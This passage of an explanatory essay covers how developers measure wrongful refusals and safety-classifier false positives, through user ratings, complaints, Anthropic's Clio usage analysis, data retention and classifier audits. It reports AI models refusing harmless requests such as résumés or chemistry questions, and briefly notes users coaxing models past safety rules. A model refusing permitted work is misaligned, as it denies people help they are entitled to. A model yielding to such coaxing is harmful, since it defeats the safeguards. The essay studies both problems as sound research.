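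The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but users who had acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't really their own gave far fewer. The researchers think this is because the signs of the last two harms often include regret, whereas someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it. If so, ratings can reveal a harm only after the user has noticed it.

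Sharma and colleagues did not compare refusals with answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the result is a reason not to use ratings to decide which refusals to remove. Users may mark down a refusal to rule on whether someone's partner is a narcissist, then later appreciate it.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in the public chat logs. An automated tool gave slightly higher toxicity scores to user messages whose replies were later praised than to randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users praised models for not refusing improper requests. Many of the prompts that led to praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer that treated all praise as a sign of success would therefore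 count some serious safety failures as successes.

The mix of ratings can also shift over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rating data during 2025, but they could not say why. They suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may rate them for that reason, which would give everything else a larger share. The same could happen with refusals. If 100 of 1,000 thumbs-downs concern refusals and the other 900 fall to 450 with the next model, the share about refusals rises from 10% to 18% even though the number of refusals hasn't increased.

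### Complaints inside the conversation

Users give far more feedback in their messages than through buttons. Liu and colleagues studied this feedback by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They sorted negative feedback into four types: rewording the request, saying that the reply was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. Two researchers independently labelled about half the conversations and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback.

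The amount of feedback found depends heavily on how feedback is defined. In WildChat, Liu and colleagues found feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used the same categories but had a model do the labelling, and found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in all 148,715 such conversations and found them in about 13%, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. The samples also differ, but the range from 13% to 88% suggests that "the share of users who complained" is hard to interpret without a definition.

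Automatic detection adds errors. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Nam and colleagues had more success with a simpler task, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of programmers' messages as positive, negative or neutral. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating, and matched human labels 75% of the time. At first it often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

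This method misses people who leave straight away. A third of the Cider Chat conversations contained only one message from the user, so there was no reaction to analyse. Nam and colleagues found that programmers who stopped using the tool had been somewhat more negative in the preceding weeks, but the correlation was weak, at 0.15.

Liu and colleagues concluded that refusals don't cause much of this negative feedback. In each set of logs, they compared 1,000 turns that led to negative feedback, 1,000 that led to positive feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. The refusal rate was about the same in all three groups, which suggests that people complain mostly about bad answers.

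I think this is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 2.5% refusal rate they found in LMSYS-Chat-1M, each group would contain about 25 refusals. Refusals could have been 50% more common before negative feedback, and the difference would still have been within the margin of error. WildChat had fewer than ten refusals per group. Also, people who left after a refusal wrote no complaint, so their refusals could not appear in the negative group.

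Researchers also disagree about whether the content of complaints is useful. Liu and colleagues used complaints to generate better replies and trained models on those replies. The models improved on short, simple questions but not on longer, harder ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual way of judging the results hides the benefit. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked two models to revise the original replies, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

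They then picked out the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a strong AI judge choose between the two versions. For the larger model's revisions, the judge only chose the fixed version 34% of the time. This evidence is limited, because another AI decided which problems were fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed with a human's only slightly more often than chance. In a cleaner test, which used errors the researchers had planted, agreement was high and complaints still helped.

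People reviewing refusals should keep the user's next message, because a grader that sees only the request and the refusal may miss a misunderstanding that the user then explains. The label should still depend on what the model could have known when it refused, since a user can claim anything afterwards.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Their example of a complaint that doesn't is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Developers need to make the same distinction among complaints about refusals. Someone who wants an assistant to drop every health warning may be expressing a personal preference, which a developer could meet with a setting instead of changing the model for everyone.

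### The case of GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that handled the archery question better, on 3 March 2026, partly in response to complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant refused safe questions and sounded preachy. The complaints revealed a fault that the company's tests had not made obvious, and feedback is good at finding such faults.

OpenAI then said that the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals", but gave no figure. It didn't say how many people had complained, either.

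It did give figures for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). One of its two tests used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. The new model's hallucination rate on these was 22.5% lower than earlier models' with web search and 9.6% lower without it. On the other test, which covered fields such as medicine and law, the rate was 26.8% lower with web search and 19.7% lower without it. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, but again gave no figure for refusals.

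OpenAI had a way to turn complaints into a test, and used it for false claims but not, at least publicly, for wrongful refusals. One likely reason is that false claims are easier to check. To label a refusal wrongful, someone has to apply the policy, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases.

A number would have been especially useful here because some safety scores got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published a day before the launch, gives the model's scores on the Production Benchmarks, which penalise only unsafe answers. On average, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant, with declines for sexual content and self-harm. A model that refuses less will tend to lose points on such a test, but the decline could also have had other causes. Without a figure for wrongful refusals, outsiders can't tell how much more helpful the model became. OpenAI's live testing,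 however, showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and the company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

A test of flagged refusals could follow the same pattern as the one for factual errors. The developer would collect conversations that users had flagged as wrongly refused, ask policy staff to confirm them, and run both the new model and the old model on the same requests. Suppose the old model refuses each of these requests 30% of the time. Every original conversation contains a refusal because it was selected for one, but on a second run the old model would refuse only 30% of the requests. If the new model also refuses 30%, the refusal rate hasn't changed, but a team that compared the new model with the original conversations would report a 70% drop in refusals.

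The test would also need some requests that the model should refuse. Otherwise, a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score.

### From complaints to a count

Even a well-built test of this kind doesn't show how many people a model wrongly refuses, because it includes only conversations that users complained about. The team in the March and April example would have the same problem if it read only the refusals with a thumbs-down. In March, 80 of the 140 thumbs-down refusals were wrongful, or 57%. Applying that share to all 10,000 refusals would give an estimate of 5,700 wrongful refusals, when the true number was 4,000.

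A random sample of all refusals avoids this problem. If the team labelled 200 refusals from each month, it would expect to find about 80 wrongful ones in March (40%) and about 55 in April (27%). Multiplying these shares by each month's total refusals gives roughly 4,000 and 3,000 wrongful refusals, an improvement that didn't show in the ratings. With samples this size, each share has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points, just small enough to distinguish the two months.

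The thumbs-downs are still worth reading. If 15 of them come from people asking about medicine for their pets, the team has found a topic it may not have thought to test. It can sample refusals on that topic, whether or not anyone complained, and add the worst cases to its offline evaluations. It makes sense to use feedback to find refusals worth reviewing, and labelled random samples to estimate how common such refusals are.

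## Finding wrongly flagged topics with privacy-preserving usage analysis

A developer can only sample refusals on topics it has thought of, and complaints come only from people who bother to complain. Usage analysis avoids both limits by sorting a large sample of conversations by topic to show analysts where flags or refusals are unusually common. The best documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio* how the tool works and how they used it to find harmless topics that Anthropic's safety classifiers were flagging.

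### From conversations to a map of topics

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and records several attributes, or facets, of each one, such as its length, its language and what the user wanted. A program can count the messages, but for most other facets a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads the conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. In one of the paper's examples, from the public WildChat logs, a user typed a garbled question about how to "solve gpu consume" while training a model. Haiku summarised this as a request for help with reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

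A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Anthropic doesn't disclose k, because people running networks of fake accounts could use it to work out how much traffic they can send before it shows up as a cluster.

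Next, a larger model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside, which helps it distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The GPU question went into a cluster about technical guidance on developing large language models.

A big sample produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. The model proposes broader headings, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best, and then renames the headings to match what they contain. It repeats this until there are few enough headings to browse. The GPU question's top-level heading was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which is too vague to be much use, so someone looking for refusals would need to work at the lower levels.

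Finally, analysts explore the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map, and can colour them by any facet. Tamkin and colleagues mention that clusters could be coloured by their fraction of refusals, but they don't publish such a map. If chemistry homework had a much higher fraction of refusals than physics homework, an analyst would know to look at chemistry first.

The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, of which $45 would pay for Haiku to read and summarise them. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens. Long sessions with coding agents would therefore cost much more.

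### How accurate the topics are

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio clustered the chats without access to the topics and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

On a second set of chats, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude was evasive when writing and summarising the chats. Clio's accuracy in a study of refusals would probably be closer to 84%, because refusals are concentrated around such subjects.

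People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A long conversation about a crime novel that includes one question about arsenic could therefore end up in a cluster about poisons. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

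These tests measured whether Clio identified the topic. Anthropic warns in the appendix that the original paper did not validate facets that judge the model's behaviour, and "Did the assistant refuse?" is such a facet. A developer would have to check it against human labels, as with any other refusal grader.

### Comparing flags with concern scores

In its most detailed published search for false positives with Clio, Anthropic analyzed 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needing immediate review, such as an explicit threat of violence). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

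The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The useful clusters were the ones that didn't fit the pattern. These invented figures show how an analyst would read them:

| Cluster | Conversations | Flagged | Average concern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning weekly meals | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | Both agree it is harmless |
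| Writing phishing emails | 500 | 60% | 4.2 | Both agree it is harmful |
| Revising cover letters | 4,000 | 8% | 1.1 | Suspected false positives |
| Translating explicit stories | 600 | 2% | 3.4 | Suspected missed harm |

The cover letters have a much lower flag rate than the phishing emails but more flags in total (320 versus 300), so an analyst should look at the number of flags as well as the rate.

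In the real data, the researchers found several harmless topics that the classifiers were flagging by mistake:

- **Résumés and job applications.** Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers reacted to the personal details in these documents, because Anthropic's policy bans using Claude to target or track people.
- **Programming questions close to security or networking.** The classifiers flagged several clusters of these as harmful.
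- **Combat statistics from *Dungeons & Dragons*.** The paper's made-up example lists a paladin's armour, hit points and sword damage. A classifier could presumably mistake this for a discussion of real violence.
- **Choosing profile pictures and headshots.** The researchers don't suggest a reason for this one.

The researchers could also find false positives by clustering only the flagged conversations and looking for clusters with low average concern. This catches mistakes that comparing averages can miss. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 conversations about chemistry, and 50 are dangerous. The dangerous ones score 5 for concern and the rest score 1, so the average is 1.2. If the classifier flags 50 harmless conversations and misses all the dangerous ones, the flag rate is 5%, the same as if every flag were right. Clustering the flagged conversations separately would reveal the problem, because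 all 50 would score 1.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the ground truth, but another model assigned it. They had people score 200 conversations on the same scale, half of them chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The rank correlation between the human and model scores was 0.84, so the two sets of scores put the conversations in a similar order, but they may still have disagreed about which conversations were harmful. If people had given every conversation a score from 1 to 4 and the model had scored each one exactly one point higher, the rank correlation would have been perfect.

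The comparison also can't find mistakes that the scorer and the classifiers share. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also treated the paladin's sword as a sign of harm, the cluster would have had a high concern score along with its many flags, and the flags would have looked correct.

A low concern score doesn't prove that a flag was wrong, either. In 2024 Anthropic's policy prohibited using Claude for political campaigning, and campaign material made up most of the election-related activity the company removed. A leaflet for a council candidate would probably score 1 or 2 for safety, so correct flags on such leaflets would look like false positives. Someone still has to check the suspected clusters against the policy.

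The paper also doesn't report how many of the wrongly flagged conversations ended in a refusal. Anthropic uses classifiers to monitor conversations and take action on accounts as well as to block replies, so a flag on a résumé doesn't necessarily mean that the user received a refusal.

The paper also doesn't report an overall false positive rate. The comparison couldn't produce one, because the researchers looked for the clusters with the biggest discrepancies, which are not a representative sample of flags. They give no figures for how many résumés or *Dungeons & Dragons* conversations the classifiers flagged.

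The published results also leave out business customers, so they would not include a case where a classifier wrongly blocked a drug company that used Claude through its own software.

### Applying the method to refusals

A developer could look for wrongful refusals by replacing the flag rate with a refusal rate. The developer would suspect wrongful refusals in clusters with many refusals and low concern, and reviewers could then label a sample of refusals from each.

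The concern score would need to change, though. Its scale gives potential self-harm as an example of a 4, "very concerning", because someone should probably review the conversation, but that doesn't mean the model should refuse to talk to the person. If an assistant wrongly refused many people in distress, their cluster would have a high refusal rate and a high concern score, so some of the most harmful wrongful refusals would look justified. It would be better to score whether the policy allows an answer to the request.

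The scorer should also receive the request without the assistant's reply, because a refusal could bias the score used to evaluate it. A reply like "I can't help with that" might raise the score by suggesting that the request was harmful, or lower it because the user got nothing dangerous.

Anthropic warns that if a facet asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Asking "What was wrong with this refusal?" would therefore make every refusal look wrongful. The developer can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable", or by first using a separate classifier to select the conversations that contain a refusal.

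Cluster names have the opposite bias. Clio prompts its model to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic says the names sometimes "assume the worst". For example, a cluster of ordinary legal guidance may be named "uncredentialed legal advice". An analyst who sees many refusals in that cluster might conclude that they were justified.

Anthropic also advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends counting conversations in fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains. For refusals, the fixed categories could be full answer, partial refusal and outright refusal.

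### Rare topics

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a service's 1,000,000 weekly conversations concerned poisoning or overdose, and the model wrongly refused 5% of those. A Clio run on 250,000 of the service's conversations would include about 500 on these topics, of which about 25 would be wrongful refusals.

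K-means might group those 500 with 4,500 other questions about medicines, of which the model wrongly refused about 14 (0.3%). The cluster would have 39 wrongful refusals in 5,000 conversations, or 0.8%. That is above the background rate of 0.3%, but many of the thousands of clusters would reach 0.8% by chance or because of rightful refusals.

Clio can do better if the analyst already suspects a topic. A small model can first screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, so that Clio clusters only the relevant conversations. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections, screening for conversations related to American politics or voting. Screening for poisoning and overdose would leave about 500 conversations with a refusal rate of 5%, and the clusters might show that most of the refusals concerned a specific situation, such as children who had swallowed tablets. But the search would not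 be open-ended, because the analyst would have to think of poisoning first.

### How Clio protects privacy

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the clusters has the same instructions, and a final model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private details.

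Tamkin and colleagues tested the result on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor that had been right on 98% of a difficult test set. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The researchers' definition of private information included details that could identify a 15-person business.

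Some of these protections don't apply to safety work. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises anonymised and aggregated results when the company uses Clio for research or to study product usage. In safety runs, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This lets them find and ban abusers, including a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine spam.

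Analysts don't need to know who users are to find topics that the classifiers wrongly flag, such as résumés. A developer could therefore keep the full privacy protections for this work and reserve account-level access for investigating abuse. The best argument against this is that minimum cluster sizes hide small topics, where some of the worst refusals may be. As a compromise, the developer could remove the minimum sizes but keep the results unlinked from accounts.

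Strict privacy also makes mistakes harder to detect, because analysts who can't open the conversations can't check whether a cluster that looks harmless really is. In 2026, Anthropic withheld one facet from outside researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters.

There is also disagreement about how well Clio protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that an attacker who planted conversations in a local copy of Clio could often recover medical details from other, synthetic chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real system, partly because it announces the dates of a study's sample only afterwards and draws conversations at random from very heavy traffic. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London failed to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was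 about to publish, after two weeks of trying. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test didn't consider someone who knew a study's design in advance, such as an outside researcher's acquaintance. The dispute mainly concerns published clusters, and a developer looking for false positives can keep its clusters private, which removes most of an outsider's opportunity to extract personal details.

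### Keeping business conversations for 30 days

Clio can only analyse conversations that the developer still has. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or replies. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on that model and others of similar capability for 30 days. It said it would do this to detect attacks that are only visible across many requests, and to identify and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new models on the data.

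According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Nothing changed for consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept conversations.

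Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that companies in regulated industries had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the requirement also led some independent evaluators to withhold their private test prompts.

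The case for retaining requests is that nobody can review a flag after the request has been deleted. If a classifier blocks a bank's fraud team 50 times and Anthropic keeps only the count, it can't tell whether the blocks were mistakes.

But this argument doesn't justify keeping everything. To find false positives, reviewers need only the flagged requests, and often a sample is enough. A random sample of 1,000 would show what share were harmless to within about three percentage points. Unflagged requests are useful for finding harm that the classifiers missed and for connecting the parts of a long attack. These separate purposes seem to be the main reason for the policy, since *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains it entirely in terms of detecting misuse and doesn't mention false positives.

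Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting staff see the text. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details. By early September, Anthropic had announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (23 November 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers.

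Thirty-day retention is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that it applies to, including Fable 5.2. It also says that eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with no retention while they move to the new system. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, so they can be wrongly blocked.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that, under the new arrangements, monitoring alerts can go straight to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and clear false positives. These staff may well judge better than Anthropic's reviewers, since a bank's security team, for example, knows which employees are paid to test its defences. But Anthropic may not learn that an alert was wrong unless the customer tells it. OpenAI's customers can likewise choose to share information when they appeal. Both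 companies would then mainly see the mistakes that customers thought worth reporting, which is also the weakness of relying on consumers' complaints.

If 40 banks each clear five false alerts about the same kind of fraud report, no single bank has enough examples to see a pattern, but together they have 200. Customers could help by returning a short, standard verdict for each alert, such as "harmless, fraud investigation", without sharing the underlying text. Neither company has described such a system in its announcement.

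### Systems with formal privacy guarantees

Clio's protections rely on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer is perfect. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any published result:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

In differential privacy, a smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including or leaving out someone's conversation can make a given result at most about 11% more likely. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces free-form descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues cite Urania, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, as a system that does provide formal guarantees.

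Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise, which makes small groups harder to see. Suppose a developer publishes the number of refusals in each cluster with ε = 0.1, and one conversation can change a count by at most one. The standard method would add or subtract no more than 30 from each count about 95% of the time. A cluster with 2,500 refusals would still be easy to find, but one with 25, like the overdose refusals in the earlier example, could appear to have none or more than 50.

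A developer could reduce the problem by analysing more conversations, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. With all 1,000,000 conversations instead of a quarter of them, there would be 100 wrongful refusals about overdoses, so noise of 30 would matter less.

### Refusals in later studies

Usage studies, including OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, mostly aim to describe what people use assistants for. Refusals do come up in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). It reports on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies using Clio. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but never saw the conversations.

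One of the groups, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, studied how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. Its early results show that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. This fits other researchers' findings that people dislike refusals, but it doesn't measure the cost of refusals. The published summary combines refusing with disagreeing, gives no rate for either, and doesn't distinguish wrongful refusals from justified ones.

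The pilot also showed that it is hard to write good questions for conversations that nobody can read. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. But WildChat has more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A question about refusals could fail in the same way, since someone asking for a rude limerick and someone debugging a firewall will get different kinds of refusal.

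Anthropic has published the results that the three groups received, so other researchers can search them for topics where refusals are common. Before sharing the results, the company redacted or removed a few clusters, including some that described how users got around its safeguards. Some evidence of wrongful refusals may therefore be missing, because people who reword a harmless request after being refused can look much like people evading safeguards in a short summary.

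## Auditing safety classifiers for false positives

Clio showed Anthropic that its classifiers were flagging résumés, but not how often the classifiers were wrong overall. To measure that, a developer can run a classifier on real traffic, have people check random samples of its verdicts, and calculate error rates. People who publish these figures often confuse three different rates.

### Flag rate, false positive rate and precision

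The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose a service handles 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 5,000 queries, including 95 of the harmful ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 5,000 flagged ÷ 10,000,000 queries | 0.05% |
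| False positive rate | 4,905 harmless and flagged ÷ 9,999,900 harmless | 0.049% |
| Precision | 95 harmful and flagged ÷ 5,000 flagged | 1.9% |

This classifier flags 95% of harmful queries and fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones, yet about 98% of its flags are wrong. As with the refusal grader, this is because harmless queries outnumber harmful ones, here by about 100,000 to one.

When nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate closely approximates the highest possible false positive rate. It is a poor guide to precision, which depends on how many queries are harmful. If the service received 2,000 harmful queries a day and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 6,800 queries, 1,900 of them correctly. Precision would rise from 1.9% to 28% because more people were misusing the service, but harmless queries would still be flagged at the same rate.

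A classifier with low precision may still be worth keeping. This one wrongly flags about 52 harmless queries for each harmful one it catches. That might be acceptable if the harmful queries concern nerve agents and a flag only sends the query to a weaker model. It would be much harder to defend if a flag closed the user's account.

### How a low average can hide a high rate

Suppose 10,000 of the day's harmless queries come from professional biologists, and 3,000 of those are among the 4,905 false positives. The false positive rate is then 30% for biologists and about 0.02% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.049%, although the biologists would find the service close to useless.

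Anthropic's tests show a milder version of this pattern. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block help with chemical weapons, using examples that a model generated from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they raised it by 3.4 points, from the 3.6% that the model already refused without them. The researchers call these conversations benign, but they describe checking only that the conversations were about chemistry, so a few of the blocks may have been justified.

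The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. I wouldn't expect them to block a quarter of chemists' real requests, since those are rarely exam questions. But the results suggest that false positives become more common as the chemistry becomes more advanced. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers didn't understand the science well enough, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection.

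Google found a similar gap in cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probe Google selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless single questions about security (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked) and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about it. The 11.5% figure is rough. The published rates for those conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 of them, and seven flags out of 61 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 22%.

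The gap between false positive rates on ordinary prompts and on harmless security questions is partly deliberate. Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. A classifier's score would therefore stay the same if it flagged 25 percentage points more of the security questions and one point less of the ordinary prompts. The researchers say that occasionally flagging harmless security questions is acceptable, but that flagging ordinary prompts should almost never happen.

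Security questions are a small part of traffic, so this weighting probably keeps the total number of false positives low while wrongly flagging more questions from people who work in security. Their questions didn't affect the final threshold either, because Kramár and colleagues set it using only ordinary prompts and short attacks.

### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers score each item and flag anything above a threshold. Before an audit, the developer needs a sensible threshold, and public chat logs are a convenient way to find one. The developer runs the classifier on a large set of chats, nearly all of them harmless, and chooses a threshold that only a small share of the scores exceed. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 chats, for example, the developer would set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score.

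*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat in this way for several newer Anthropic classifiers, with a target of 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues set looser limits, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones, and up to five percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks.

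A developer targeting a false positive rate as low as 0.1% needs a large set of chats. If the developer used 10,000 chats, only ten would score above the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

A precise threshold may behave differently on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two designs to a 0.1% rate on WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The designs guarded different models, so the traffic may explain some of the difference, but a developer who looked only at WildChat would have expected the same rate from both.

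### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the developer runs the classifier on live traffic and records which queries it flags, but doesn't act on the results. Even if the classifier flags half of all biology homework questions, it doesn't block any answers. The developer can also use saved scores to count how many queries a different threshold would have flagged, without running the test again.

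A shadow deployment can't show how people respond to being blocked. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may reword it three times and trigger three more flags, so the flag rate could rise once blocking starts. It could fall later if frustrated biologists take their questions elsewhere.

The developer also has to specify which flags to count, because many systems have more than one stage. In Anthropic's final 2026 design, a probe that takes little compute screened all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system then combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of all traffic. For a service with 10 million queries a day, that means 550,000 queries sent to the stronger classifier and 5,000 flagged. Only the flags affect users, unless the second stage slows down their answers.

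### Labelling the flags and the misses

Next, people label a random sample of the flagged items. Suppose reviewers label 500 of the 5,000 flags in the earlier example and find ten harmful queries. Precision is then about 2%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 3.6%. That range is wide, but the false positive rate varies very little across it. Between 96.4% and 98.9% of the flags were wrong, so the false positive rate is between 0.048% and 0.049%.

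Reviewers need to know exactly what the classifier is supposed to block. Sharma and colleagues' input classifier had instructions to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. If a novelist taught Claude the grammar of an invented language, flagging the conversation would therefore be correct under the rules, even though the novel was harmless. If reviewers have only the labels "harmful" and "harmless", some will count this as a mistake and others won't. A third label, for harmless items that the rules deliberately block, keeps such cases separate and lets reviewers measure how much harmless use the rules block.

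Reviewers also need to look for harmful queries that the classifier missed. Otherwise, a team can improve its false positive rate and precision just by raising the threshold. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 queries, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and a higher threshold cuts this to 2,500 flags, including 60 harmful ones. The false positive rate falls by about half and precision rises from 1.9% to 2.4%, but the number of missed harmful queries rises from five to 40.

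Random sampling is as poor at finding these misses as it is at finding rare refusals. A random sample of 10,000 queries would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one of the original classifier's five misses. Reviewers are more likely to find misses among queries that scored just below the threshold, or among those that a slower and more accurate classifier flags. The developer can also run known harmful requests through the classifier and count how many it catches. These three methods don't give an unbiased count of the misses in live traffic, but each can show that a new threshold lets more harmful queries through.

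### Breaking down the results

The audit should report separate false positive rates for topics and groups of users, because an overall rate can hide a high rate among biologists, for example. Calculating these rates requires counting harmless queries as well as flags. If 60% of false positives come from chemistry, the team can't tell whether chemists are badly served until it knows how many harmless chemistry questions the classifier let through. Sharma and colleagues used a model to pick out the chemistry conversations in WildChat, and the same approach would work on live traffic. Topics from a tool like Clio can suggest which groups to examine.

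Groups of users are harder to identify than topics, since people rarely state their profession. A developer could use what it knows about business accounts, such as whether the customer is a hospital or a security company. It could also use an account's history, although a biologist who has been blocked repeatedly may have stopped asking the questions that would identify them as one.

At a false positive rate of 3.4%, someone who asks 30 chemistry questions a day would have about one blocked every day, while at 0.05%, someone who asks 30 questions a day would have one blocked about every two months.

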